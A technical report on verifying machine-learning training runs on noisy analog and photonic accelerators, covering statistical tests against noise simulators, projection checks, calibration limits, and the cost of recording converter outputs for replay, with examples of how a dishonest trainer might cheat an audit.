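The bias is a fifth of the noise in a single step, but it becomes the larger error after 25 steps whose gradients vary in direction. Unequal pulse strengths produce this kind of bias because the drift they cause keeps its direction when the gradients change theirs. A verifier who knows the pulse response of every device can include the drift in the replay, but one who knows only the average device cannot remove the part that differs between devices.

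Training can also enlarge differences that already exist. Once the two sets of weights differ, they produce different gradients, and later steps may bring them closer together or push them further apart. Suppose every difference grows by a factor g per step. The accumulated noise is then larger by a factor of

√((g^(2k) - 1) / (k · (g² - 1)))

Over 50 steps, this factor is 1.3 if differences grow by 1% per step, 5.0 if they grow by 5%, and 0.45 if they shrink by 5%. These rates are illustrative, and in a real network differences grow in some directions and shrink in others. The ResNet-20 measurements by Jia and colleagues are weak evidence of some growth over a long run. If every step had added an independent error as large as the first one, the difference after 78,000 steps would have been about 0.28 of the reference distance, but it was 0.955.

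A shorter segment limits both the bias and the growth, but it doesn't help with fresh noise if the steps wander. With in-memory weights, it also makes errors in writing the starting checkpoint more serious. The verifier has to write that checkpoint to another array before replaying the segment there. The filamentary devices started near 90 microsiemens. Assuming the verifier can set each one to within 2% of that value, the starting error could be 1.8 microsiemens, about as much as 560 average pulses would change the conductance. The most accurate run on these devices used 1,688 pulses per device in its entire training. In a short segment, the error in the starting weights would be far larger than the change during the segment. A verifier who simulates the array digitally avoids this writing error, but still depends on how accurately the trainer read out the conductances.

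### Successful training with more noise than signal

Another simulation by Dupuis and colleagues suggests that a network can still learn when the noise in a step is as large as the step itself. They trained a network with 1.70 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each weight had 39,100 chances to move by a fixed amount, and a larger gradient made a move more likely. With backpropagation, weights moved 2,303 times on average, or at 5.9% of their chances. The network still reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for exact updates.

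The pulse counts and accuracies are results of the simulation. Calculating r requires an assumption about how the pulses were distributed. If every weight had the same probability p = 0.059 of moving at each step, then

r = √((1 - p) / p) = 4.0

so the random part of each step was four times as long as the intended part. For a step with this average probability, equal chances give the largest possible r. If the gradients followed a bell curve, r would be about 3.1. It would fall to 1 if, for example, only 12% of the weights took part in a step and each of them moved with a probability of one half.

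Training can tolerate so much noise because the noise is spread over 1.70 million dimensions. If it is spread evenly, its component along any one direction is about 1/√1,700,000, or 1/1,300, of its total length. The component along the intended step is therefore only about 0.3% as long as the step. Almost all of the noise lies in other directions, many of which barely affect the loss in a large network. Later gradients can correct the error in the rest.

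A distance check adds up the noise in all directions, including those that don't affect the network's accuracy. The following table gives the reproduction error an honest 50-step segment with r = 4 would have if the noise were physical and the verifier could not repeat it.

| Replay | Steps point the same way | Steps wander |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| Equally noisy | 0.70 | 1.37 |

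A skipped segment has an error of 1. If the steps wander, a verifier would have to either reject this honest training or accept skipped segments too. If the steps all point the same way, the honest error is below 1, but SciCheck's tenfold safety margin requires it to be below 0.1. Meeting that requirement against a noiseless replay would take such segments of at least 1,600 steps.

In the simulation, a computer's random number generator determined which weights moved, so a trainer could make every move repeatable by recording the generator's seed. Dupuis and colleagues suggest using magnetic devices with naturally random behaviour instead. The verifier could then repeat the moves only if the trainer had recorded each one. Otherwise, it would have to test whether the differences between the two runs have the statistical pattern the hardware should produce.

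## Testing a run against a model of the chip's noise

A distance check adds up all the differences between two results, whether or not they look like the chip's usual noise. A verifier who knows the distribution of the chip's errors can test more precisely, by checking whether the chip's noise could have produced this particular pattern of differences. In this hypothesis test, the hypothesis is that the trainer ran the stated computation on the stated chip, and the verifier rejects it only if it would make the record extremely improbable.

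To test a run this way, the verifier needs a noise simulator, a digital model of the chip that predicts the average output and how far individual outputs scatter around it. The tests are standard statistics, but their application to analog training is derived here with illustrative values. Only values with a named source are published measurements.

### What honest residuals look like

For each output y_i, the simulator predicts a mean μ_i and a standard deviation s_i. The verifier subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

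z_i = (y_i - μ_i) / s_i

The result is a standardised residual. In the running example, s_i is 1.04 converter steps, which combines one step of fresh noise with the rounding error. If the simulator predicts 30.4 steps and the converter recorded 32, the residual is 1.54. About 12% of readings from an honest run miss the prediction by at least that much, so this residual is unremarkable. But over many readings, the residuals from an honest run should be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

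A mean other than 0 points to a bias, for example from weights that differ from the stated ones. A variance above 1 points to an additional source of error. A variance below 1 is also suspicious, because the trainer may have calculated the outputs on a digital chip and claimed that they came from the array. Those outputs would contain only rounding error, so the variance would be about 0.08. They would pass any distance check, since they would lie closer to the prediction than outputs from the array.

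Correlations need more care because honest chips have them, such as those from laser fluctuations or from the shared reference errors that Karfakis and Gupta describe. Even weak correlations matter if the simulator leaves them out. Suppose every pair of the 512 outputs has a correlation of 0.01. The variance of their sum is then 1 + 511 · 0.01 ≈ 6.1 times as large as it would be for independent outputs. A bias test designed to reject one honest run in a million would instead reject about one in 37.

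The simulator therefore has to predict the whole covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each output and the covariance of each pair. The verifier then calculates

z = Σ^(-1/2) · (y - μ)

which turns correlated errors into independent ones with a variance of 1. An unexpected correlation remains visible afterwards. A single pair of outputs takes many readings to test, but the verifier can find an error common to the whole array quickly by looking at the sum of its outputs.

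### How small a deviation the verifier can find

The average of n independent residuals has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Suppose the verifier wants to reject an honest run at most once in a million times. It then sets the threshold at 4.75/√n. To let a dishonest run pass at most 1% of the time, the dishonest bias has to lie another 2.33/√n above the threshold. A bias of δ noise standard deviations is therefore detectable if

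n ≥ ((4.75 + 2.33) / δ)²

For δ = 0.01, this gives about 500,000 conversions, or roughly 980 reads of the array's 512 outputs. This bias is about a hundredth of a converter step, far too small to see in a single reading. Detecting a 1% change in the variance takes about twice as many conversions.

The bias doesn't have to be the same at every output. If the verifier suspects a particular substitution, such as weights compressed to 4 bits, it can calculate how each output would change and give more weight to the outputs that would change most. Let δ now be the vector of these changes, ||δ|| its length, σ the noise in one output and n the number of reads. The condition becomes

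n · ||δ||² / σ² ≥ 7.08² ≈ 50

It is harder to find a deviation whose pattern the verifier doesn't know. Suppose the trainer reads the same input n times and the verifier averages each of the d outputs over these reads. It can then add up the squares of the averages, each divided by its expected variance σ²/n. For an honest chip, this sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). A deviation δ raises the mean by n · ||δ||² / σ². To stand out from the normal fluctuation, this increase has to exceed a multiple of √(2d):

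n · ||δ||² / σ² ≥ c · √(2d)

With the same two error rates, c is about 7.1 when d is large. At d = 512, a more exact calculation gives c = 8.4, so the left side has to reach 270 instead of 50. If the inputs vary from read to read, so does the deviation at each output, and the verifier has to look for an unknown change in any of the array's 262,144 weights. The left side then has to reach about 5,200.

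| Typical deviation at each output | Reads needed if the pattern is known | Unknown pattern, same input repeated | Unknown change in the weights, varied inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 σ | 10 | 53 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 σ | 980 | 5,300 | 101,000 |
| 0.001 σ | 98,000 | 530,000 | 10 million |

Finding a deviation a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many reads. All these figures are for noise that is independent from one read to the next, so they don't cover the slow part of read noise.

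### Testing a whole weight update

The same gain is available when the verifier has only the weights at the start and end of a segment. Let v be the change in the weights that the verifier recomputes without noise, and u the change the trainer recorded. The verifier projects u onto v:

p = (u · v) / ||v||²

If the trainer did the work honestly, u consists of v plus noise. Let R be the length of the noise divided by the length of v, so that R is also the reproduction error of an honest segment. If the noise spreads evenly over d weights, only about 1/√d of its length lies along v. An honest segment therefore gives

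p ≈ 1, with a standard deviation of R / √d

If the checkpoint has not moved, p is exactly 0. If the trainer computes only a fraction f of the steps and all steps contribute equally, p is about f.

In the simulation by Dupuis and colleagues with 1.70 million weights, the noise in an average step was an estimated four times as large as the intended movement. The table shows the results of both checks for a segment with R = 4, assuming the steps go in unrelated directions.

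| Recorded segment | Reproduction error | Projection p |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.0 | 1.000 ± 0.003 |
| Half of the steps left out | 2.9 | 0.500 ± 0.002 |
| No movement | 1.0 | 0 |
| Random movement as long as the honest one | 4.2 | 0.000 ± 0.003 |

Unlike the distance, the projection puts these segments in the right order. It can even detect the omission of a single step out of 50. A segment missing one step has p = 0.98, which is 6.5 standard deviations below the honest value, so the test would reject about 96% of such segments at a false rejection rate of one in a million.

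The test also works with a noisy replay, but less well. If the verifier's chip is as noisy as the trainer's, the replay's own noise makes it longer than v, and an honest segment gives p ≈ 1/(1 + R²). For R = 4, this is 0.059 with a standard deviation of 0.0008. The verifier can still distinguish honest work from no work by a wide margin, but its estimate of the fraction computed is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.3.

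Noise in real devices complicates these figures. With in-memory updates, weights with larger intended changes also receive more noise, which makes the standard deviation of p about 1.4 times as large if the intended changes follow a bell curve. The occasional huge jumps that Dupuis and colleagues recorded in filamentary devices make extreme values of p more common than a bell curve predicts, so the verifier can't use a bell curve to set a one-in-a-million threshold. To reduce the effect of these jumps, it could limit how much any single weight contributes to the projection.

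Noise also changes the weights, so later gradients differ from those in the replay. Over a long segment, this can move p away from 1 even if the trainer was honest. The verifier can estimate the effect by simulating many noisy replays. Or it can check single steps, where it and the trainer compute the gradient from the same starting weights. For this, the trainer has to save a checkpoint before and after every step the verifier might select.

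A projection close to 1 confirms that the trainer made the expected movement, but it doesn't rule out an additional change at right angles to that movement.

### Checking matrix products with random vectors

A test on individual outputs requires a prediction for each one, so the verifier must repeat every multiplication digitally. For a batch of 512 inputs on the example array, this takes 512³, or about 134 million, multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm, a method for exact arithmetic, checks a matrix product with far fewer multiplications.

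Suppose the trainer claims that Y = W · X, where W holds the weights and each column of X is one input. The verifier draws a vector r of 512 entries, each +1 or -1 at random, and compares Y · r with W · (X · r). Because it computes X · r first, the verifier needs only three matrix-vector products, or about 786,000 multiplications, which is 171 times fewer than recomputing W · X. In exact arithmetic, a false Y fails this comparison with a probability of at least one half, and each further random vector at least halves the chance of missing the error.

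On an analog array, even honest products fail the exact comparison, so the verifier has to test whether the difference between the two sides is larger than the expected noise would explain. Each entry of Y · r combines 512 noisy readings, so its noise is √512 ≈ 23 times as large as that of one reading. An error of 10 standard deviations in a single reading would stand out in a direct comparison, but the noise in this sum hides it.

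The loss is smaller if the deviation is spread over many readings. With k random vectors, the total squared deviation must then be about √(512/k) times as large as in a direct test of all the outputs to be detected. This factor is 23 for one vector and 5.7 for sixteen. Using sixteen vectors still takes only about one-eleventh of the computation of a full recomputation.

The verifier must draw r after the trainer has committed to Y, because a trainer who knew r could change two readings in the same row so that their deviations cancel in the sum.

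The shortcut also works only for errors that act like a change in the weights. If the verifier has measured a cell's programming error, it can include the error in W. Voltage loss and clipping in the converter vary with the input, so the verifier would have to calculate them for each input or allow for them in the test.

### How noise simulators work

The best-documented noise simulator for memory arrays is probably AIHWKit, an open-source program from IBM. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*. A user defines a network in PyTorch and replaces some layers with simulated analog ones. AIHWKit then adds errors to each multiplication, using essentially the equation given earlier for phase-change arrays, with further terms for input noise and digital output scaling. It can also simulate in-memory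 updates, including pulses whose effects vary between devices.

Some of its device models come from measurements. For phase-change memory, IBM fitted the programming error, drift and slow read noise to measurements of many physical cells. With typical settings for a 512 by 512 array, the simulated error of a matrix product one second after programming is 13%, close to the 12% estimated earlier from a weight error of 3%.

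AIHWKit's purpose is to predict how well a network will work on analog hardware, and it makes several approximations that suit this purpose:

- It calculates the voltage loss separately for each column, with a quadratic formula in place of the full circuit equations.
- It applies slow changes such as drift only between batches, and leaves it to the user to judge whether that is realistic.
- It assumes that all cells were programmed at the same moment, although real cells reach their targets at different times.
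- It usually treats fast noise as a bell curve that is independent for each output.

A network may classify images equally well with or without these details, but a test for a bias of a hundredth of a standard deviation is much more sensitive to them.

Users also need a new model for each kind of device. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) built one for one type of resistive memory by measuring its programming noise and how its conductance settled afterwards. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) draws random errors from tables of measured values that depend on the conductance, instead of using a fixed formula for the noise. Such tables can reproduce lopsided distributions or frequent large errors, but it would take a very large set of measurements to learn much about one-in-a-million events.

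Photonic simulators are often built for purposes other than predicting a chip's noise. SimPhony, which Zhu and colleagues use to compare accelerator designs, estimates energy, chip area, memory traffic and required laser power. *PISim* (2026) simulates laser noise and thermal drift, but only in relative units. Its developers have yet to calibrate it with a manufacturer's data or compare its predictions with physical chips, though they plan to do both.

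### How closely simulations match chips

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, provide some of the most useful measurements. Each core of their chip holds a 256 by 256 matrix. They programmed random weights into every core, sent in 2,048 random inputs and calculated the weights that best fit the outputs. This let them separate errors that act like wrong weights from other errors, such as read noise, converter errors and voltage loss.

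When each weight used a single phase-change device, inaccurate weights caused nearly all of the error. With up to two devices per weight, the weights became more accurate and the other errors became noticeable. In both cases, a verifier that can measure the stored weights can correct for most of the error.

The chip study also compared a simulation with the chip on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The network classified 93.67% of the images correctly in software, 92.23% on the chip with one device per weight, and 92.81% on the chip with up to two devices per weight. A simulation that included only the weight errors and digital rounding nearly reproduced the chip's accuracy. However, Le Gallo and colleagues had measured those weight errors on the same cores with the same network, so the result supports the form of the noise model but doesn't establish that it could predict the accuracy of a chip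 they had not measured.

Accuracy is also a lenient standard for a noise simulator. On the same chip, an image-captioning network scored almost the same on average as its software version, though some individual captions differed. A verifier tests individual outputs, so agreement between averages is not enough.

*CiMBA* (2025), a design for reading DNA sequences with analog chips, has the same limitation. Its developers measured a phase-change array with more than a million cells and configured AIHWKit to match those measurements. They then programmed a trained network into the array and tracked its drift for a day. The network's accuracy with the drifted weights matched the prediction. The developers caution that a chip with newer devices could behave somewhat differently.

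Some comparisons involve no physical array. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* tests a fast model against a detailed circuit simulation of one 512-row column. This is a useful check of the fast model's approximations, but it would miss any effect that both simulations leave out.

For photonic chips, researchers usually report fidelity, which is 1 if the measured and predicted matrices agree perfectly. *Effective programming of a photonic processor with complex interferometric structure* (2025) compared a chip with its digital model at 100 random settings of the three heater currents. The average fidelity was 99.6% and the lowest was 99.2%. This sounds like an error of less than 1%, but fidelity depends on the square of the error. If F is the fidelity as defined in that experiment, the typical difference between matrix entries, relative to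 their size, is

√(2 · (1 - √F))

or 6.3% at the average fidelity and 9% at the lowest (calculated from the reported values). These figures include errors in measuring the chip. Applied to the running example, a 6.3% error in a typical output of 30 steps would be 1.9 steps, almost twice the fresh noise.

Small errors in each component add up in larger meshes. Ranjan and colleagues simulated a 10 by 10 mesh with phase errors of 0.04 radians and some thermal crosstalk. The average fidelity was 0.899, and a correction procedure raised it only to 0.920. They define fidelity without the square, so even the corrected value corresponds to a difference of about 40%. A model that assumes the intended phases would therefore be of little use to a verifier.

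The choice of quantities to calibrate also matters, because light detectors measure power, which does not directly reveal the light's phase. In *Unveiling gauge-invariant on-chip phases from light intensity* (2026), two ways of programming a 12 by 12 mesh matched the intended powers equally well, but one had a phase fidelity of 0.996 and the other only 0.690. A check of the powers alone would have missed this difference, which can affect later results if the outputs interfere with each other. However, a digital model trained only on power measurements correctly predicted both phase fidelities, which is encouraging for verifiers.

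### Errors that more data cannot remove

Taking more readings reduces random errors but not errors in the simulator. If every prediction from the simulator is 0.01 standard deviations too low, then after 500,000 conversions an honest chip would look exactly like the dishonest one in the power calculation, and the verifier would reject the honest chip 99% of the time.

The verifier therefore has to allow for the largest calibration error it considers possible, b. It must accept any average residual between -b and b, with some allowance for random scatter. If the simulator is wrong by b in one direction, a dishonest deviation of up to 2b in the other direction still leaves the average residual within this range. Taking more readings does not lower this limit. With b = 0.05 standard deviations, a deviation of up to 0.1 standard deviations could go undetected even after a billion readings.

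Calibration errors that differ in sign from output to output partly cancel in an average over unrelated weights and inputs, but an error in overall scale does not. If the simulator overestimates every weight update by 1%, honest segments have a projection p of 0.99 instead of 1. This shift of 0.01 is three times the random spread in the example with R = 4, so the verifier could no longer reliably tell an honest segment from one with a missing step.

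Calibration also takes data. When the verifier estimates an array's weights from m random inputs, its predictions are still off by about √(number of inputs to the array / m) noise standard deviations. The 2,048 test inputs on the 64-core chip would leave an error of about 0.35 standard deviations. Reducing the error to 0.01 on the 512-input example array would take 5.1 million inputs. Running them would take less than three seconds at the speed the 64-core chip reached in its precise mode, about 1.9 million products per core per second.

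Three seconds is acceptable for an array that keeps its weights all day, but a trainer who rewrites the array after every batch of 128 examples would have to run 40,000 calibration inputs for each training example. In practice, the verifier would have to treat the programming error as random and include it in the covariance matrix. Examples in a batch share the same wrong weights, so their residuals are correlated, and averaging over the batch removes little of this error. To reduce it, the verifier would have to average over many separate writes.

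A calibration also becomes outdated. Syed and colleagues measured a drift exponent of 0.006. Under the power law for drift, a typical output of 30 steps then falls by a hundredth of a step when the time since programming grows by 5.7%. This takes less than three and a half minutes if the verifier calibrates the array one hour after programming, and about 80 minutes if it calibrates after a day. A temperature change of 0.03 degrees has the same effect, at the 1.3% per degree that Syed and colleagues found in low-conductance cells.

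The verifier can correct for the average drift. In AIHWKit, for example, the simulated chip measures a set of reference outputs right after programming and again later, then rescales all outputs by the ratio of the two. This doesn't remove the differences in drift between cells. In simulations based on a million measured phase-change cells, *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training* (2024) found that the error of a matrix product grew in proportion to the logarithm of time. Recalibration is therefore most urgent soon after each write, when the error grows fastest.

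The trainer should not control any of these measurements. If the noise has a true standard deviation of one converter step but the trainer supplies calibration data showing two, the verifier will expect a variance of 4 instead of 1. The trainer can then add deviations with a variance of 3, or about 1.7 steps per output, without failing the variance test. It could also report a false mean to hide a constant bias, or calibrate the chip at an unusual temperature. The verifier also cannot rely on residuals that the trainer calculates, because Nguyen and colleagues found that fabricated runs with copied statistics passed every statistical detector they tried.

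The verifier should choose the calibration inputs at random, mix them with the ordinary workload and decide when to send them. Otherwise, a trainer could recognise the calibration inputs and process them differently. *LCAP* (2026), for example, offers an attractive shortcut by estimating the correction for an unfamiliar photonic chip from its responses to a few fixed inputs, but a dishonest trainer who knew those inputs could prepare suitable answers in advance. So far, the method has worked on simulated chips whose manufacturing errors follow a common pattern.

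## Recording converter outputs so that the rest can be replayed

Nobody can reproduce the new noise an array adds on each run, but the converter turns each noisy output into a digital number that the trainer can save. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the converter follows the analog addition and supplies the digital outputs that the rest of the chip uses. If the arrays only multiply and digital circuits do everything else, noise, drift and programming errors can affect the run only through these outputs. A verifier who has the saved outputs can replay the digital part of the run bit for bit and can again compare hashes without any tolerance.

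*Accountable Virtual Machines*, by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, applies the same idea to ordinary computers. Its system runs a program inside a simulated computer and logs the events that the program does not determine, such as the timing of a hardware interrupt. An auditor starts from a saved snapshot, feeds in the logged events at the same points and checks that the outputs match. On an analog accelerator, the log would hold the converter outputs instead. The scheme and calculations below are derivations unless a source is cited.

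### From record to check

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a complete procedure for checking fine-tuning on GPUs. If converter outputs were added to the record, the procedure would work as follows.

1. During each step, the trainer saves every converter output, along with the checkpoint, the batch and the random seeds. It doesn't need to record the inputs to the arrays, because the verifier can calculate them.
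2. The trainer hashes the records into a tree and publishes the root.
3. After this commitment, a new random number determines which steps the verifier checks. It can come from a public beacon, a service that publishes such numbers at regular intervals.
4. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint and calculates the input to the first array. It takes the array's output from the record instead of multiplying, applies the nonlinear function, and so obtains the input to the next array. It continues in this way through the forward and backward passes to the weight update.
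5. The new weights must match the trainer's committed weights exactly. A missing record counts as a failure, since a trainer could otherwise blame a broken disk whenever the draw hit a fabricated step.

Xia and colleagues tested the digital procedure on a language model with 7 billion weights. In a run of 100 steps, they planted a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. The verifier drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported an update of size zero instead of about 0.085. It then stopped, and separate targeted checks found the other two faults. In further experiments with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps, and every bit matched.

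An analog system would need the same deterministic software for its digital part, but adding partial sums would be easier to repeat than on a GPU. A large matrix spans several arrays, and the chip converts each array's partial sum before adding these sums digitally (*IMC-CLINIC*, 2026). Converter outputs are whole numbers, so their sum is the same in any order as long as it fits into the available bits. For the remaining floating-point operations, the verifier may not need the same type of GPU as the trainer, since Cankaya reproduced GPU results exactly in software.

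### What an exact match leaves open

If the replayed digital steps match exactly, the verifier can conclude that the trainer applied the stated loss function, learning rate and optimizer to the recorded numbers. The match doesn't show that the arrays produced those numbers from the stated inputs.

Suppose a trainer sends forbidden photographs through the arrays and saves the outputs, but lists permitted photographs with the same labels in its record. The trainer calculates the first layer's gradient from the permitted photographs, so that layer learns badly, but all later layers learn from the forbidden ones. Every digital step is consistent with the record, so the replay matches to the last bit.

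Haeberlen and colleagues also acknowledge that an auditor can't verify logged inputs that didn't come from the network. They examined 26 programs for cheating in the online game Counterstrike. Replay would have exposed all of them, but it would have exposed 22 only because of how their makers had built them. A cheater could instead run an aiming program outside the simulated computer and send its commands in through the USB port. The log would then record those commands as ordinary player input.

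To close this gap, the verifier has to test the recorded outputs against a model of the chip's noise. The record makes this test much stronger because it gives the verifier the exact digital input to every array, so each output can be compared with the prediction for that one multiplication. Without the record, errors from earlier layers would make the verifier's input to a later layer differ from the trainer's. In the example, the first layer's outputs would not fit the permitted photographs. The test also needs far less data than the replay, since a single token produces hundreds of times more outputs than the verifier needs to detect a very small shared bias.

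### The size of the record

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 3ND multiply-accumulates (a multiplication followed by an addition). The forward pass, the backward pass through the layers and the calculation of the weight gradients take ND each. In the running example, each conversion covers 512 multiply-accumulates. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

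3 · (7 × 10^10) · (1.5 × 10^13) / 512 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 conversions

At one byte per converter output, the record takes 6.2 zettabytes, or about 200 million 30-terabyte hard drives. A single token produces 410 megabytes. By comparison, the log that Haeberlen and colleagues recorded during a game of Counterstrike grew by about 148 megabytes per hour.

If each step uses 4 million tokens, its record takes 1.6 petabytes. A checkpoint with the weights and the Adam optimizer's two running averages, all in 32-bit numbers, takes 840 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 as much. In digital verification, longer segments save storage because they need fewer checkpoints. Here, checkpoints add so little storage that the trainer can save one at every step, which lets the verifier check single steps.

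The total depends heavily on the design of the chip:

| Design | Size of the record |
|---|---|
| Arrays compute all three kinds of product | 6.2 zettabytes |
| A digital processor computes the weight gradients | 4.1 |
| Arrays handle only the forward pass | 2.1 |
| Arrays receive 8-bit inputs one bit at a time, and the trainer saves every reading | 49 |
| The trainer saves sums over 16 arrays instead of each array's output | 0.6 |

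*Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) describes sending inputs bit by bit over several cycles as typical. Yang, Dong and colleagues combine such partial results as electric charge before converting them, which reduces the number of conversions (*A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator*, 2026). They report 6.6 times the throughput of a conventional design that converts first and adds digitally. Fewer conversions would also shorten the record of converter outputs.

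The method in the last row of the table works because a replay needs only the numbers that later digital steps use. The sum of sixteen 8-bit outputs fits into 12 bits, while the separate outputs take 128. However, the sum contains the noise of all 16 arrays, so the verifier would need 16 times as many readings to find a given deviation in one of them.

### Committing, drawing and deleting

The verifier needs records only for the steps it draws. At 4 million tokens per step, the run has 3.75 million steps. As in digital verification, if a tenth of the steps are fabricated, an average of 30 independent draws will usually catch the run. The records for 30 steps take up 49 petabytes, about 1/125,000 of the full record.

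The trainer doesn't know in advance which records the verifier will draw, but it can commit to the run in instalments, as in SciCheck, and delete the records that aren't drawn. A 90-day run produces about 790 terabytes of converter outputs per second. With one draw per minute, the trainer has to hold 47 petabytes while it waits, in addition to the steps already drawn. Storing both takes about 3,200 hard drives, instead of 200 million for the whole run.

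A trainer using a deterministic digital chip can recompute a deleted intermediate result from an earlier checkpoint. An analog array would produce different numbers the second time, so a verifier who becomes suspicious of a step later can't recover its deleted result.

Early deletion also limits how the verifier can choose its sample. Xia and colleagues rank all the steps of a finished run by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes are, and sample more often from the top of the list. With sample sizes calibrated on known faults, this reduced the median audit time by 49% or 67% when the fault was an altered learning rate. It raised the median by 38% when the fault was skipped updates, which did not stand out in the ranking. If the trainer deletes records every minute, the verifier can rank only that minute's steps, about 29 of them.

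Sampling does not reduce the hashing, because the commitment has to cover every step before the sample is drawn. In ReplayAudit, hashing and saving the records added less than 1% to the training time, but that system fine-tuned only small matrices added to a fixed model and did not hash petabytes of intermediate results. If each processor core can hash 5 gigabytes per second, hashing 790 terabytes per second would occupy about 160,000 cores. By comparison, about 2,000 digital accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could do the entire training run in the same 90 days. Unless hashing becomes much more efficient, recording every output would therefore cancel the advantage of using analog chips.

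Dedicated hashing circuits next to the converters would help. Saving only the sums over 16 arrays would also help, lowering the requirement to about 15,000 cores. A secure device inside the accelerator could also choose steps secretly in advance and hash only those, but the verifier would then have to trust that device as well. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a related system for digital chips, in which a secure processor helps log a workload's computations and check them by random recomputation. It estimates that developing the description language and checking system would take about 20 person-years.

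### How far the record can shrink

A noise simulator predicts most of each output, so the trainer could save only the difference between the output and the prediction. What remains is mainly fresh noise, which nobody can predict. Information theory sets a lower limit on the average number of bits needed for each value, called the entropy. For noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ converter steps, the entropy is approximately

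H ≈ log2( σ · √(2πe) )

For σ = 1, this gives 2.05 bits. The formula treats the noise as continuous, but the outputs are rounded to whole steps. If the prediction falls exactly on a step, the output equals it 38% of the time, is one step away 48% of the time, and is further away 14% of the time, which gives a slightly higher entropy of 2.10 bits. Even a perfect simulator could therefore shrink 8-bit outputs only by a factor of 3.8, reducing the full record from 6.2 to 1.6 zettabytes. Doubling the noise adds about one bit per output.

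To calculate the predictions, however, the trainer would have to repeat every multiplication digitally, which is the work the arrays were supposed to save, so it would make sense to compress only the steps that the verifier has drawn. Without a simulator, the trainer can exploit only the fact that most outputs lie near zero. If the outputs follow a bell curve with a typical size of 30 converter steps, each still takes about 7 bits. With a simulator that leaves out programming errors, which shift a typical output by 3.6 converter steps in the earlier example, each difference between the predicted and actual output takes about 4 bits.

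A coarser converter shrinks the record much further. With 4 bits, each step is 16 times as wide, so the noise is a sixteenth of a step and the simulator usually predicts the output exactly. The limit falls to about 0.16 bits per output, or 0.13 zettabytes for the run. The record then resembles the rounding logs that Srivastava and colleagues used for GPUs, in which few entries matter. But the network may no longer learn, since even 6-bit converters were too coarse for backpropagation in simulations by Dupuis and colleagues.

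### Training that already uses measured outputs

Some laboratories already pass measured outputs to digital training software, which suggests that capturing them is feasible at a small scale. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) describes physics-aware training, in which the physical system performs the forward pass and a digital model of that system supplies the backward pass. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the model can be imperfect, because its gradient only needs to point in approximately the same direction as the true one.

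*Arbitrary control over multimode wave propagation for machine learning* (2024) used this method to train a programmable light guide. It attributes the method's success partly to the software calculating the error from the system's real output. This also suits a verifier, because the measurements have to reach the computer anyway and every later step is digital. A trainer who saved the forward measurements and the digital model could let the verifier replay those later steps.

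*Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) went further and recorded the chip's responses before training. The chip was DYNAP-SE, whose analog circuits imitate nerve cells, and the recordings covered every training and validation example, twice at each of 16 combinations of two settings. The training software then used the recordings to estimate gradients that it could not obtain directly from the chip. Ren and colleagues also used measured outputs directly when they trained their small network on a photonic core.

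The goal of these experiments was accuracy, not verification, and a large model would be much harder to train this way. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes retraining with the hardware in the loop as the most accurate way to adapt a network to an analog chip, but slow and hard to scale when access to the hardware is limited. The paper also explores a software model that could replace most of the passes through the chip.

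### Designs that leave little or nothing to record

Chip designers have strong reasons to avoid conversions, and each conversion they remove leaves one fewer number in the record. Converters can take up to 60% of an accelerator's energy and nearly 80% of its area, according to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs*. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites a lower estimate for one design, in which the converters and other surrounding circuits together use about half of the energy and a third of the area. In Zhu and colleagues' model of photonic chips, converter power doubles with each additional bit.

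For inference, Ulmann and colleagues describe an ideal accelerator that keeps signals analog through all layers and converts only the final output. A verifier would then see only the input and the final output. If 20 layers add equal, independent errors, detecting a given deviation takes about 20 times as many readings as after a single layer.

Backpropagation with digital gradients would still need conversions between the layers or a digital model, but other training methods avoid both. Ulmann and colleagues describe equilibrium propagation, in which the network is a circuit that settles into a state of minimum energy, once freely and once while a weak force pushes its outputs toward the desired values. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltage drops across its device in the two states. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) presents a circuit that performs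 the backward pass by running a second time with the error as its input, and tests it in transistor-level simulations. If such circuits also update their weights locally, the values inside the network never become digital.

Guo and colleagues call their photonic training fully analog, but their experiment used a converter to measure the loss and digitally controlled voltage sources to set the two weights. Recording only the measured losses and the random changes to the weights would probably be enough to replay all the weight settings. However, each loss value combines the errors of the whole network, so a verifier would learn much less from testing it than from testing the output of a single array.

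In-memory updates are the hardest case. If the trainer saves the random seeds, the verifier can work out which pulses the chip sent, but not how the cells responded. If the chip never reads the new conductances, the trainer has no exact weights to hash, and the verifier can't replay the training exactly after the first update.

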